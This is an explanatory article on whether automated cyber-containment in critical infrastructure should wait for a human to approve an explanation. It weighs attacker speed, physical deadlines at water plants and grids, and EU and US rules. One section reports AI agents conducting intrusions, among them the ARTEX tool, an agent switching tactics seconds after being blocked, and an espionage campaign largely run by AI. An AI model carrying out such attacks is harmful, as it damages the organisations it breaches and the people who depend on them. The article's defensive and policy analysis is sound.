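# Explanation requirements and the speed of automated threat response in critical infrastructure

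## How automated threat response works and where explanation enters

Automated threat response is the use of software to recognise a cyberattack and act against it with little or no human involvement. It grew out of intrusion detection, the automatic monitoring of a computer or network for signs of misuse. Neupane, Ables and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Intrusion Detection Systems (X-IDS)*, trace that term to a paper James Anderson wrote in the early 1980s and credit Dorothy Denning with the first functional design a few years later. Operators still rely on stored signatures of known attacks and on simple thresholds. Tolay (2026), in *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge*, gives the usual reason for adding other methods, which is that a modified attack can evade a signature and a slow one can stay below a threshold. Machine-learning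 detectors instead learn from recorded traffic what normal and hostile activity look like. Neupane and colleagues say these detectors have high detection rates, but that their nested, non-linear structure makes it hard to identify what in the data produced a given alarm.

The alarms go to a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches alerts and responds to attacks. Its most urgent task is containment, which means stopping an attack from spreading, for example by cutting a computer off from the network. Where software is allowed to order containment by itself, it can disconnect a computer for reasons that nobody on the team has seen. The dispute over explanation is about whether containment should wait until someone has seen those reasons.

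### Control networks and office networks

When an office security team cuts off a healthy laptop, it inconveniences one employee. A similar mistake can do more harm in operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical processes such as pumps and circuit breakers. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, explains that office security programmes typically protect the confidentiality of information first, then its integrity, then its availability. OT programmes put physical safety first, availability second and confidentiality last. The guide states, "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable." Rebooting a suspect machine is routine in an office but may not be an option in a plant, where engineers often plan outages days or weeks ahead.

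A defensive action can therefore cause some of the same harm as an attack. The incidents NIST says an OT operator should expect include loss of view, in which staff can no longer see the process, and loss of control, in which they can no longer steer it. A defender who cuts the wrong link produces the same condition. In its guide, NIST warns that mitigation may involve shutting down a process or disconnecting communications, and that staff need to understand and communicate the effects on operations during the incident. Many OT sites are also far from anyone who could repair the damage by hand.

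False containment, meaning containment triggered by a false alarm, therefore does more harm here than in an office. In *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, the American and Australian cyber security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, count unnecessary downtime from false alarms among the main risks of AI in OT. They advise operators to limit AI's active control of OT unless a human is in the loop. Seven partner agencies joined them in the guidance, including the NSA, which announced it on 3 December 2025 (NSA, 2025).

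### One alert from measurement to restoration

The example throughout is an invented town water plant that runs its pumps and chemical dosing through programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that read sensors and control equipment. Engineers change the controllers' programs from an engineering workstation, often a general-purpose Windows or Linux machine that NIST says operators can secure like ordinary office equipment. An intruder therefore needs only the skills to break into an office computer to take over the workstation and get within reach of the pumps.

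At 02:40, somebody logs in to the workstation with an engineer's account, and the machine starts connecting to controllers it has never contacted before. This person may be an intruder with a stolen password, or the engineer, called out of bed to fix a dosing fault.

Automated threat response starts with network sensors, which record which machine contacts which, how often and for how long. Software then summarizes these records as features, such as the rate of new connections, the number of failed attempts, the variety of destinations, and how far a machine's activity departs from its usual pattern. This step takes time because most of these features describe activity over a set window and are of little use until the window ends, so a longer window gives better evidence but delays the alarm.

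Next, a detection model converts the features into a score and raises an alert if the score exceeds a threshold. In Tolay's design, which is conceptual and comes without measurements, the score goes to a policy controller, a separate program that also considers the device's importance and recent alert history. The controller then selects from a list of actions that people have approved beforehand, so the score never triggers a block directly.

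The explanation comes next, if the operator has asked for one at this point. A list of numerical feature weights would be little use to a tired analyst. Tolay wants the software to translate the weights into operational language. For the water plant, the explanation might read, "The workstation contacted eleven controllers in four minutes, instead of the usual three, after a login outside the account's normal hours."

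A person now reads this and approves the proposed action, rejects it or picks another. In a plant, it is not always obvious who that person should be. NIST wants OT security staff to help interpret network alerts, because telling a passing disturbance from an attack takes knowledge of the plant's normal state. But OT security is often a duty employees have on top of their other work, according to an article for BCS, the UK's chartered institute for IT, by Kelsey Collington and colleagues from Glasgow University, the energy company EDF and a British defence laboratory. So the person approving the action at 02:40 may well be an operator whose main job is to keep the water flowing.

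Enforcement carries the decision out. The water plant has three actions to choose from:

- **Limit the workstation's traffic.** A firewall caps its connections or blocks new ones to the controllers, and leaves the rest of its traffic alone. A genuine engineer would be slowed down, and an intruder might still find a way through.
- **Isolate the workstation.** It loses every network connection. The controllers go on running the programs they already hold, so water continues to flow, but nobody can correct a dosing fault from that machine.
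- **Stop the physical process.** Pumps and dosing halt, and the town lives on stored water. If an intruder has already altered a controller's program, isolating the workstation comes too late and this may be the only action left.

In the last step, restoration, staff lift the limit or reconnect the machine, check that the controllers hold the right programs, and restart whatever they stopped. NIST puts human and environmental safety ahead of restarting the operation. In Tolay's design, restrictions expire automatically unless someone extends them, and an operator's override or new evidence can end them sooner. The speed of restoration determines how long a false containment disrupts the plant, but it doesn't affect whether the response stops the attacker in time.

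The technology does not determine when in this sequence the explanation must come. Tolay lets urgent, reversible actions proceed and computes the explanation in parallel, so that it is ready when someone must decide whether to extend or undo the action. An operator could instead require the explanation before the system acts.

### Kinds of explanation

Neupane and colleagues describe interpretability as a human's ability to understand a model's reasoning without additional explanation. *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (2022) similarly treats interpretability as a passive property of the model and explainability as something a method actively does for a user. An interpretable model is one a person can follow directly, such as a short decision tree. If the water plant's detector were a tree with the rule "more than five unfamiliar controllers, and a login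 outside normal hours", the path through the tree would be the explanation.

Most opaque models need a separate method to explain their outputs, and the result is called a post-hoc explanation. Two common methods are LIME, which fits a simple model to the opaque model's behaviour near a single case, and SHAP, which divides the score for that case among the input features. The faithfulness of these explanations, meaning the degree to which they report what actually determined the model's output, is uncertain. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) acknowledges that post-hoc explanations may not always follow the true rationale of a prediction. An analyst could read a plausible explanation about unfamiliar controllers when the score rose for some other reason.

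"Post-hoc" has two senses. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) uses it for explanations that a method computes after the model's training, independently of the model's design. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) calls an explanation post-hoc if its time, t_E, is later than the time of the event it explains, t_X, whatever the method. *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* (2023) criticizes inconsistent usage in general.

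The term "post-hoc" is even more confusing in automated response, because an explanation can come after the model's decision but before the action that follows. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) defines post-hoc explanations as those generated once the model has made a decision. At the water plant, that decision is the alert, and the workstation is isolated later. A SHAP explanation that appears on the analyst's screen one second after the alert and ten minutes before the isolation is therefore post-hoc. Someone who hears that a product offers "post-hoc explanations" may wrongly conclude that it acts first and explains later.

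From here on, "post-hoc" refers only to the method of explanation, not its timing. A prior explanation is one that the system must deliver, and a person must usually accept, before the action. An after-action explanation is produced after the action. Either timing is possible with any method. For example, the analyst can read a decision tree's path the next morning as an after-action explanation, or wait for a post-hoc explanation before isolating anything, which makes it a prior explanation.

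### Why people want the explanation first

The plainest reason to explain an alert before acting on it is that it may be a false alarm. According to *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure* (2026), an analyst in a security operations center (SOC) faces hundreds or thousands of alerts, and an explanation of why an alert is likely correct helps the analyst confirm it faster. If so, explaining first adds a step but saves some of the time the analyst would otherwise spend searching the logs unaided. Whether the explanation is worth the delay depends on how long the investigation would have taken without it, and on whether anyone would have insisted on an investigation at all.

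Explanations also help in choosing the right action. An alert containing only "workstation, 0.94" gives no basis for choosing a traffic limit over isolation. One that names the affected controllers may show that limiting a few connections is enough, or that a controller's program has already changed and isolation will not help. The same paper stresses that knowing how an intruder got in lets defenders block re-entry and write patches. But that work follows containment, so it is a weak reason to delay the first action until an explanation is ready.

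Explanation also matters for accountability. CISA and ASD's ACSC hold that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, and warn that a model whose decisions are hard to understand is also hard to audit and correct. Legal duties apply as well. An auditor can work from a record made afterwards, but a person who must answer for the decision has a stronger claim to see the reasons in advance. It is therefore important that organisations settle whether the operator makes the final decision or supervises the machine's decisions with the power to intervene, a question Collington and colleagues raise in their BCS article. An operator who makes the final decision needs the reasons before the workstation is isolated, while a supervisor can read them once it is offline.

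All these benefits depend on explanations good enough to base decisions on. CISA and ASD's ACSC encourage operators to explore explanation tools, but call it an open question whether the techniques would be adequate for OT.

### The delay as a sum

If a person must accept an explanation before the system acts, the steps follow one another and their durations add up. Containment succeeds only if

detection time + time to compute the explanation + time to read and approve it + enforcement time ≤ time budget.

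The time budget starts when the first record that indicates the attack reaches the monitoring system, and ends when containment can no longer prevent the harm in question. Detection time is the part of the budget between that record's arrival and the alert. Anything the intruder did before leaving a trace shortens the budget.

Published figures give a rough idea of how long the automated steps take. *ASTRO* (2026) presents an anomaly detector for industrial processes, using data from SWaT, a water-treatment testbed whose sensors report once a second. The model takes 12.4 milliseconds on average to process one sequence of readings. This figure covers only running the model, not the wait for enough abnormal readings or any action against the attacker, so it does not support *ASTRO*'s conclusion that the system is ready for real-time mitigation in live plants. *Large Language Models as Explainable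 Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports a median of 0.91 seconds for detection and explanation together, with 99 per cent of cases within 1.51 seconds. Those values exclude outliers such as network spikes, which a defender would have to plan for. Even with a full second of waiting for the next sensor reading, the two systems together would take about two seconds.

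*Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) states that human decisions and approval workflows typically dominate total response time, and that the defensive action itself may need several minutes. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it suggests that a faster explanation method alone will save little time. Taking the explanation out of the response sequence, as Tolay proposes for urgent actions, saves the time needed to compute it. It saves reading and approval time only if nobody has to approve the action either, but then nobody has the chance to catch a mistake before the action is taken.

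The time available to respond to the 02:40 alert depends on which harm the response is meant to prevent. Isolating the workstation can prevent a change to the controller program only until the intruder uploads it, perhaps a few minutes after the login. Stopping the process can still keep unsafe water out of the town's pipes after the upload, as long as the badly dosed water is still inside the plant.

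## How much time the defender has

How much time the defender has at the water plant depends on how fast the intruder works and how quickly a harmful command makes the water unsafe. Security companies have timed intruders for years, and engineering standards give the deadlines for physical equipment. These times range from milliseconds to months, so requiring an explanation before the defender acts can be harmless in some cases but leave too little time to respond in others.

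### Breakout time

The most quoted figure is breakout time, the time between an intruder's first access and their move to another system. The American security company CrowdStrike (2026) puts the 2025 average at 29 minutes among criminals working for profit, and the fastest case at 27 seconds. It also reports an intrusion in which data theft began within four minutes of first access. The company's 2018 report gave an average of 1 hour and 58 minutes, according to Columbus (2026) in *AI agents are making breakout time obsolete*.

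Until breakout, a team can end the intrusion by cutting off one computer. After that, it has to find out how many computers the intruder has access to. But breakout time starts at first access, while the time budget starts at the first suspicious record. Someone who logs in with a stolen password may not leave one for a while, and CrowdStrike reports that 82 per cent of its detections in 2025 involved no malware. If the harm occurs when the intruder reaches the next machine, as at the water plant, where that machine is a controller, the budget can be much shorter than the breakout time. An intruder who starts on an office computer has further to go, so the team may still be able to protect the pumps after the first breakout.

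The average breakout time is also a poor target for a response team. If nine breakouts take 10 minutes and one takes 200, the average is 29 minutes, but a team that needs 20 minutes to respond would be too late for nine of the ten. The average leaves out intruders whom defenders stop on the first machine, because they have no breakout time. If defenders stop slow intruders more often, the intruders counted in the average are faster than intruders overall.

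### Hand-offs in seconds, intruders who stay for months

Mandiant, Google Cloud's incident-response business, times a different event, the hand-off of access from a criminal group that only breaks in to a second group that steals data or encrypts machines for ransom. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time from first access to hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The hand-off is faster because the first group, which used to sell its access on underground markets, now often installs the second group's malware or network tunnel during the original infection.

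This pattern appeared in only 9 per cent of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, up from 4 per cent in 2022, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The 22-second median covers only this small subset. It measures the time until the second group has access, which the group can then use on its own timeline, as Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) explains. In one case that Help Net Security describes, the second group began working at the keyboard about 70 minutes after the infection, then destroyed backups and deployed ransomware. The hand-off was far too fast to stop, but a defender who had removed the infection within the hour would probably have prevented everything the second group did.

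Mandiant tracks dwell time, which TechTarget's *News brief* defines as the time from the first signs of compromise to detection. The median fell from 416 days about fifteen years ago to 11 days in 2024, then rose to 14 days in 2025, largely because of espionage and North Koreans who take IT jobs under false identities. The median for both kinds of intrusion was 122 days.

All these numbers can describe the same attack. Suppose malware infects an office computer at the water company at noon and opens a tunnel for a second group 22 seconds later. At 13:10 somebody in that group starts typing, and at 13:15 they reach a second computer. The company notices two weeks later. The hand-off took 22 seconds, the breakout took 75 minutes and the dwell time was 14 days. Hand-off and breakout times measure how quickly attackers get through the early phases, while dwell time measures how long they go unnoticed.

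When the dwell time is 14 days, spending ten minutes on an explanation adds about 0.05 per cent to it. The delay is in detection, so an operator who wanted to shorten it would buy sensors or keep logs for longer. Mandiant found that intrusions using BRICKSTORM, a stealthy backdoor, lasted 393 days on average, while standard practice is to keep logs for 90 days.

The defender may have little time after an alert, even when the dwell time was long. An intruder who has waited for months can act within minutes, and that action may be what triggers the alert. In 44 per cent of the ransomware cases Mandiant investigated, the victim first learned of the intrusion from the attackers, when it was too late to prevent the encryption.

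### Attacks run by AI agents

CrowdStrike and Mandiant both sell incident response, so alarming figures are good for their business. Their case data may still be accurate, but each firm sees only the incidents that reach it and chooses which numbers to put in a headline. ReliaQuest, another security company, found an average breakout time of 34 minutes among its customers in 2025, close to CrowdStrike's 29. This agreement makes the average more believable because the two firms have different customers, but it isn't independent evidence because they share a commercial interest. The four minutes in the title of Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes* is ReliaQuest's fastest case.

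Some government evidence on attack speed now exists, mostly on ARTEX, a hacking tool that directs AI agents. *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (YAC News, 2026) reports that the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre tested the tool against two targets on isolated machines. It took over an outdated server for storing source code in about 35 minutes and defaced a deliberately insecure training site in about one minute. The 35 minutes exclude the time the tool spent struggling to identify the server's software version. The test used one model and two weak targets, so it gives an idea of what is possible but not of how long such attacks take on average.

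The FBI has reported that in some cases attackers using ARTEX against real victims went from first reconnaissance to administrator rights in under three hours, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *AI-hacktool Artex kraakt bedrijfsnetwerk binnen 3 uur, waarschuwt FBI*. This period begins before the break-in, so it is not directly comparable to a breakout time. The FBI also considers the attacks noisy, which helps the defender because the first suspicious record arrives sooner and the time budget starts earlier in the attack.

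The other figures come from companies. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Palo Alto Networks, also a security vendor, simulated a complete ransomware attack by AI agents in about 25 minutes. According to Columbus, Amazon's security chief described an agent that completed an attack on a decoy system in 12 minutes and 42 seconds. In a campaign against Argentine healthcare organisations, CrowdStrike saw an agent change tactics 29 seconds after the network's defences blocked its first attempt. Seventeen minutes later, the agent had extracted five scrambled passwords from the server that manages the network's accounts.

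In CrowdStrike's Argentine case, 17 minutes passed between access and breakout, long enough for a prepared team to act, although the company's president, Michael Sentonas, told its conference in September 2026 that there was "no gap left to measure". Most timings for agents fall in the same range as those for human criminals in 2025. The clearer change is that agents hardly pause. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and people stepped in at only four to six points, according to *BlueSTAR* (2026). Defenders used to gain time whenever an attacker slept, read up on an unfamiliar system or waited for a colleague. The 29 seconds in Argentina suggest that a partial block may also delay an agent for less time than it would a person.

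Nobody has yet measured the speed of attackers and defenders on the same scale. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) reviews the incident at the AI company Hugging Face, in which AI agents carried out many thousands of actions, and finds no such measure. It concludes that accounts of the incident show a need for machine-speed defence but no measured advantage for either side.

On 21 September 2026, an intruder using AI agents broke into the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a largely volunteer group that warns organisations about security holes. The agents gained full control of its helpdesk server "in seconds", DIVD said in Help Net Security's *AI agent used Zammad zero-days to breach Dutch vulnerability disclosure non-profit* (2026). According to YAC News, DIVD's monitoring raised an alert about 15 minutes after the break-in, and a volunteer first looked at it 7 hours and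 21 minutes later. DIVD contained the attacker after about 28 hours, based on both the timestamps in the YAC News article and DIVD's own figures as reported by Columbus, although the YAC News article gives the figure as 26.

Taking five minutes to compute an explanation would have made little difference over those 28 hours. But if software had been ready to isolate the server when the alert came, requiring a person to accept the explanation first would have delayed the isolation by more than seven hours, because nobody was there to accept it. A small water utility with no night shift in its SOC is in a position closer to DIVD's than to a bank's. DIVD also says that dividing its network into separate zones limited the damage. Separate zones give the defender time even when nobody is awake to respond.

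None of these cases took place in OT. The closest evidence is a 2025 contest run by the industrial security company Dragos, in which an AI agent competed against human teams on OT security puzzles. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (2025) reports that after two hours the agent had 2,900 points and one human team had 7,300, partly because the agent needed manual help with some tasks. The agent was still the first to reach 10,000 points, taking 5.42 hours and beating the fastest human team by 9.8 minutes. Puzzle-solving is weak evidence of how fast an agent could move through a live plant, and models have improved since. Still, nothing in the contest suggests that an agent would cross an unfamiliar control network in seconds.

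### Physical deadlines

Even a very fast intruder has to wait for the equipment to respond, but on a power grid that can take less than a tenth of a second. A protective relay measures current and voltage and opens a circuit breaker when it detects a fault such as a short circuit. The relay typically takes about one cycle of alternating current, which is 20 milliseconds on a 50-hertz grid, and the breaker takes another two or three cycles. IEC 61850, the international standard for communication in substations, allows 3 milliseconds for the most urgent messages, those that order a breaker to open.

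If an intruder forges such a message, the breaker opens before any explanation exists. The language-model detector's median time for detection and explanation is 0.91 seconds, about 300 times as long as the message takes. Holding back every trip message for inspection would be worse, because genuine ones would arrive too late to protect the equipment. Relays can act in time only because engineers have fixed and tested their settings in advance.

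When grid frequency falls, the defender has seconds to respond. Frequency falls when consumption exceeds generation, for instance after an intruder disconnects a large power station. The European Union's System Operation Guideline of 2017 requires power stations and batteries held in reserve in continental Europe to deliver half their contribution within 15 seconds of a large deviation, and all of it within 30. Software could compute an explanation in that time, but an operator could hardly read and assess it. Automatic controllers therefore activate these reserves, and slower reserves have about 15 minutes to return the frequency to normal.

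These deadlines apply to the last step of an attack. Before an intruder can forge a useful trip message, they must get into the substation's network and learn which message opens which breaker. This preparation can take minutes, days or months, depending on the intruder, so the defender may well have time for an explanation of why a maintenance laptop looks suspicious. The 3-millisecond deadline is therefore not a reason to leave alerts about the earlier steps unexplained.

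Temperatures change more slowly. IEC 60076-7, the international loading guide for oil-filled transformers, recommends time constants of roughly 90 to 210 minutes for the oil and 4 to 10 minutes for the windings. A time constant is the time a temperature takes to complete about 63 per cent of its change to a new level. An intruder who switches off a transformer's cooling fans would usually have to wait an hour or more for dangerous heat to build up, but one who overloads the transformer can heat the windings within minutes.

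Water also takes time to reach the pipes, and how long depends on the tank. Suppose the town plant sends 300 cubic metres an hour through a 600-cubic-metre tank, where the disinfectant has time to work. Dividing volume by flow gives two hours. Some water takes a shorter path to the outlet, so the US Environmental Protection Agency's guidance is to multiply this time by a factor for the tank's baffles, the internal walls that force water to take a longer path. With average baffles the factor is 0.5, so the first tenth of the water leaves within an hour. Without baffles it is 0.1, so the same share leaves within 12 minutes. The agency devised this calculation to make sure that water stays in contact with disinfectant for long enough. To keep a poisonous dose out of the pipes, the operator would have to act even sooner, because the first water to leave could do harm.

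The tank gives the defender more time to stop the process but not to isolate the workstation. The plant's operator may have a few minutes to isolate the workstation and, if that fails, most of an hour to stop the pumps. Stopping the pumps is the more drastic action, but it leaves more time for an explanation.

### Where an explanation fits

In the table, "fits" assumes that the alert comes early and somebody is on duty to read the explanation. The times for the invented water plant are estimates.

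| Case | Time available | Prior explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine malware on an office computer, before a second group starts work | About 70 minutes in one documented case | Fits |
| Transformer cooling switched off | Usually an hour or more | Fits |
| Badly dosed water in a tank with average baffles | Somewhat under an hour | Fits; doubtful in a tank without baffles |
| Criminal intruder breaking out at the 2025 average speed | At most 29 minutes, less the time before the first suspicious record | Fits only if detection is quick |
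| Intruder at the workstation, about to change a controller's program | A few minutes | Cannot fit unless an analyst is already watching |
| Intruder as fast as the quickest recorded breakout | At most 27 seconds | Cannot fit |
| Sudden loss of generation on the grid | 15 to 30 seconds | Cannot fit |
| Forged order to open a circuit breaker | About 3 milliseconds | Cannot fit |
| Spy who has been quietly collecting information for months | Median of 122 days before detection | Hardly matters; the delay lies in detection |
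| Ransomware that the victim discovers from the ransom note | None left for preventing the encryption | Hardly matters; detection came too late |
| Alert at night with no one on duty | More than seven hours until a person looked, at DIVD | Computing time hardly matters; waiting for approval costs hours |

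## Who requires an explanation, and at what moment

The main rules in Europe and the United States hardly ever require operators to explain an automated containment action before taking it, although people who argue about explanation often assume they do. The rules mostly call for information before an operator starts using a system, and for a person who can step in while it runs. If an analyst has to approve an isolation first, the reason is more likely to be the operator's own policy, a product setting or a contract than the law.

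### What the EU AI Act requires

The main duties in the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, concern systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 covers what the provider, the company that develops the system, must tell the deployer, the organisation that uses it. According to the consolidated text of July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the provider must design the system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must give the expected accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce it and the arrangements for human oversight. "Where applicable", they must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. A provider could meet much of this duty with a manual that the water company reads months before the 02:40 alert.

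The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires that the people who supervise the system in use can interpret its output, disregard, override or reverse that output, and halt the system in a safe state. A supervisor could exercise most of these powers after the software has isolated the workstation, and the power to reverse an output makes most sense if the system may already have acted. It isn't obvious what a safe state would be for a containment tool, because switching the tool off might leave a healthy machine disconnected or let an intruder back in.

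One paragraph of Article 14 does require confirmation before action. When a system identifies people remotely by biometric features such as their faces, the deployer may not act on the result until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. So the legislators knew how to require prior approval, and they did so for biometrics but not for power or water. Even the biometric rule requires only verification, which isn't the same as an explanation.

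The law's recitals, the introductory passages that explain its purpose, support this reading. Recital 73, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls for mechanisms that help a supervisor decide "if, when and how to intervene" and for built-in limits that the system cannot override. The Act separately gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, but Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* shows that this right excludes critical-infrastructure systems.

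### Most containment tools fall outside the high-risk list

Articles 13 and 14 may not apply to containment software. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, and its second point covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. But Recital 55, also on Mishcon de Reya's site, excludes components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes".

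The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) apply this exclusion to the power grid. Software that monitors the grid's communication networks and alerts security staff to intruders is outside the high-risk list, provided it works independently of the OT that controls the grid. A honeypot, a decoy system that attracts attackers, is also outside the list, even if its purpose is to neutralise threats in real time. That example suggests a security tool doesn't become high-risk simply by acting on its own. The Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald reads the exclusion the same way in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*.

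At the water plant, limiting the workstation's traffic or isolating it would normally count as cybersecurity. Stopping the pumps is different, because the Commission's safety functions include an AI system triggering a safe stop when a dangerous condition occurs. Software that halts dosing because the water is becoming poisonous protects people directly, whether the cause is an intruder or a broken valve. A product that both isolates computers and stops pumps would therefore be hard to describe as solely for cybersecurity.

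Whether a component counts as a safety component depends largely on the purpose its provider states. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component because the old one risked covering too many systems. Under the new wording, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property. An operator who buys a tool intended only for security and connects it to the pumps may take on the provider's duties under Article 25, which applies to users who make a system high-risk by changing its purpose.

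However, the new definition keeps a second route, which covers components whose failure endangers people or property. A containment tool that wrongly disconnects a dosing controller might fit that description. Recital 55 suggests otherwise, but recitals guide the interpretation of EU law and cannot override its articles. The Commission's draft guidelines date from May 2026, two months before the Omnibus. Secure Privacy, a compliance-software company, reports in *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* that consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year.

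The draft may also encourage vendors to build systems that only recommend a response and leave a person to act on it. The Commission puts a system that warns a grid control centre of a coming outage outside the high-risk list, partly because it doesn't act by itself and only adds to the operators' options. Vendors could limit their systems in the same way to avoid the high-risk duties. But the draft isn't consistent on this point, since it classes anomaly detection that supports decisions about shutdown procedures as high-risk. It also excludes components designed solely to prevent damage by third parties, a group that seems to include intruders, yet it counts cameras and radar that guard a site's perimeter as high-risk.

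The Commission reads the Act's critical-infrastructure entry as covering only operators that a member state has formally identified as critical under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive of 2022, which may exclude a small town's water company. According to the artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* page, the duties start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Article 14 therefore does not yet apply in October 2026, and it will not forbid automatic isolation when it does.

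### Official guidance and sector rules

The joint guidance on AI in OT comes closer to requiring prior explanation, though it is advice, not law. CISA and ASD's ACSC want operators and engineers to have enough transparency to take part in decisions, "especially for critical OT operations and actions". People cannot take part in a decision that software has already carried out, so this favours an explanation before a serious action such as stopping the pumps. Where AI is already changing control logic, the agencies recommend safety thresholds and similar triggers that let a person intervene at certain points, which is less than requiring approval of every action. They also mention "autonomous defense for both OT and IT systems" as an example of what runs on the business network.

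The agencies use softer wording on explanation, saying that operators should request outputs that document how the system reached its decision and should explore interpretable models "where possible". They are firmer about large language models, which they say almost certainly should not make safety decisions in OT. An operator following this advice could still use a language model to explain the 02:40 alert, but not to decide whether to stop dosing.

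The agencies give safety and latency as their two reasons for keeping a human in the loop when AI controls OT. Although people are slower than software, latency makes sense as a reason if conventional automation, such as a protective relay, still handles the fast work and people supervise the AI on slower tasks.

The *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is still a draft. It applies NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework to AI, so operators don't have to follow it. *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the law firm Covington, lists automated incident response among the defensive uses the draft describes. *Cyber AI Profiles*, by Farmer and Abutouq and published by the law firm Wilson Elser, finds that the draft also emphasises human oversight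 of actions that AI carries out. NIST took comments until 30 January 2026 and held working sessions in April and May. The project page, since renamed *Cyber SI Profile* ("SI" for "super intelligence"), still gives the status as reviewing comments.

The binding rules for power companies deal mainly with planned changes and preparation. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, has a cyber security series known as CIP. Jane Tran's *Why Ungoverned Autonomous Security Decisions Are a Liability in Critical Infrastructure* cites one of these standards, CIP-007, as requiring documented procedures for software patches. It also cites IEC 62443, an international series on industrial security, which assigns responsibility for authorising patches and configuration changes. These duties to have a person authorise work beforehand don't show that a person must approve emergency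 containment. CIP-007 gives a company 35 days to evaluate a new patch and another 35 to apply it or plan an alternative, but these deadlines don't apply to stopping an intruder who is minutes from reaching a controller. CIP-008, the standard on incident response, requires a regularly tested plan with procedures and assigned roles, but leaves the company to decide who may order an isolation.

Water rules also require operators to justify their response well before an attack. US law requires community water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including those to computers and automated systems, and to prepare an emergency response plan. In the EU, the NIS2 Directive of 2022 requires covered energy and water companies to have measures for handling incidents, and their management to approve those measures and oversee their use. Separate duties to keep logs and report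 incidents apply after an attack.

| Instrument | What someone must explain or approve | To or by whom | When | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | How to interpret outputs; accuracy, limits and oversight arrangements | Provider to deployer | Before deployment, with interpretable output during use | Binding from December 2027 for high-risk systems in Annex III; not for pure cybersecurity tools |
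| AI Act, Article 14 | Enough for a person to interpret, override, reverse or stop the system | The supervising person | Built in before deployment, available during use | As above |
| AI Act, Article 14, biometric rule | The identification of a person, which needs verification | At least two competent people | Before action | Remote biometric identification only |
| Joint guidance of CISA and ASD's ACSC | Reasons for outputs, where possible | Operators and engineers | Before critical actions, by implication | Advice |
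| NIST's draft profile | Oversight of actions by AI | The organisation's own staff | No binding moment | Voluntary draft |
| NERC rules on patches | Assessment of the patch and plan for applying it | The company, with records for auditors | Before planned work | Binding on covered grid companies |
| NERC rules on incident response | Response procedures and roles | The company, with records for auditors | Before an incident | Binding on covered grid companies |
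| US water law | Risks and emergency plans | The water company, which certifies to the US Environmental Protection Agency that it has done the work | Before an incident | Binding above 3,300 people served |
| NIS2 | Security measures, including incident handling | Management | Before an incident | Binding through national law |

### Approval rules that operators set themselves

An operator may still have good reasons to make the software wait, and one is the next audit. Tran, a product marketing manager at the security company OPSWAT, advises companies to check whether their security platform records who authorised each change. She considers a record insufficient if it shows only that "the system decided". Her advice doesn't require an approval button for every action, though a cautious manager could easily read it that way. The auditor asks who authorised the action, not exactly when, and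 Tran herself accepts automated workflows that run under policy-based approvals.

Whether a person must approve a response to a threat can depend on the product a company buys. OPSWAT's management platform requires an administrator to initiate every action, so its buyers get human approval whether or not any rule requires it. Other products, such as Microsoft's Defender for Endpoint, let customers choose between fully automatic removal of threats and levels at which a person must approve removal first. A plant that kept the cautious setting after a trial period may now require approval without anyone having decided that it should.

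Purchasing contracts can also extend legal requirements to companies the law doesn't cover. The European Commission points out that an operator can require compliance with the high-risk rules in a contract without revealing whether the state has designated it as critical, and that operators may want to do so for security or liability reasons. A vendor that sells to several such customers will probably build the oversight functions into its standard product. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that contracts also require details of every AI feature, notice if the vendor discovers that the AI can take inappropriate action, and operator control over when AI features are on. None of these terms requires a person to approve each action, but the last lets a nervous operator switch off automatic containment.

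Fear of liability probably also encourages waiting. If the security team isolates a healthy workstation and dosing goes wrong, the team is clearly responsible for the damage. If the team waits and an intruder does the damage, most people will blame the intruder first. An employee who wants to keep his job may therefore prefer to wait even when waiting puts the town at greater risk. It is not clear that waiting is legally safer, though. NIS2 makes managers answerable for their company's security measures, and a response plan that leaves a known attack running until morning could be as hard to defend as a mistaken shutdown.

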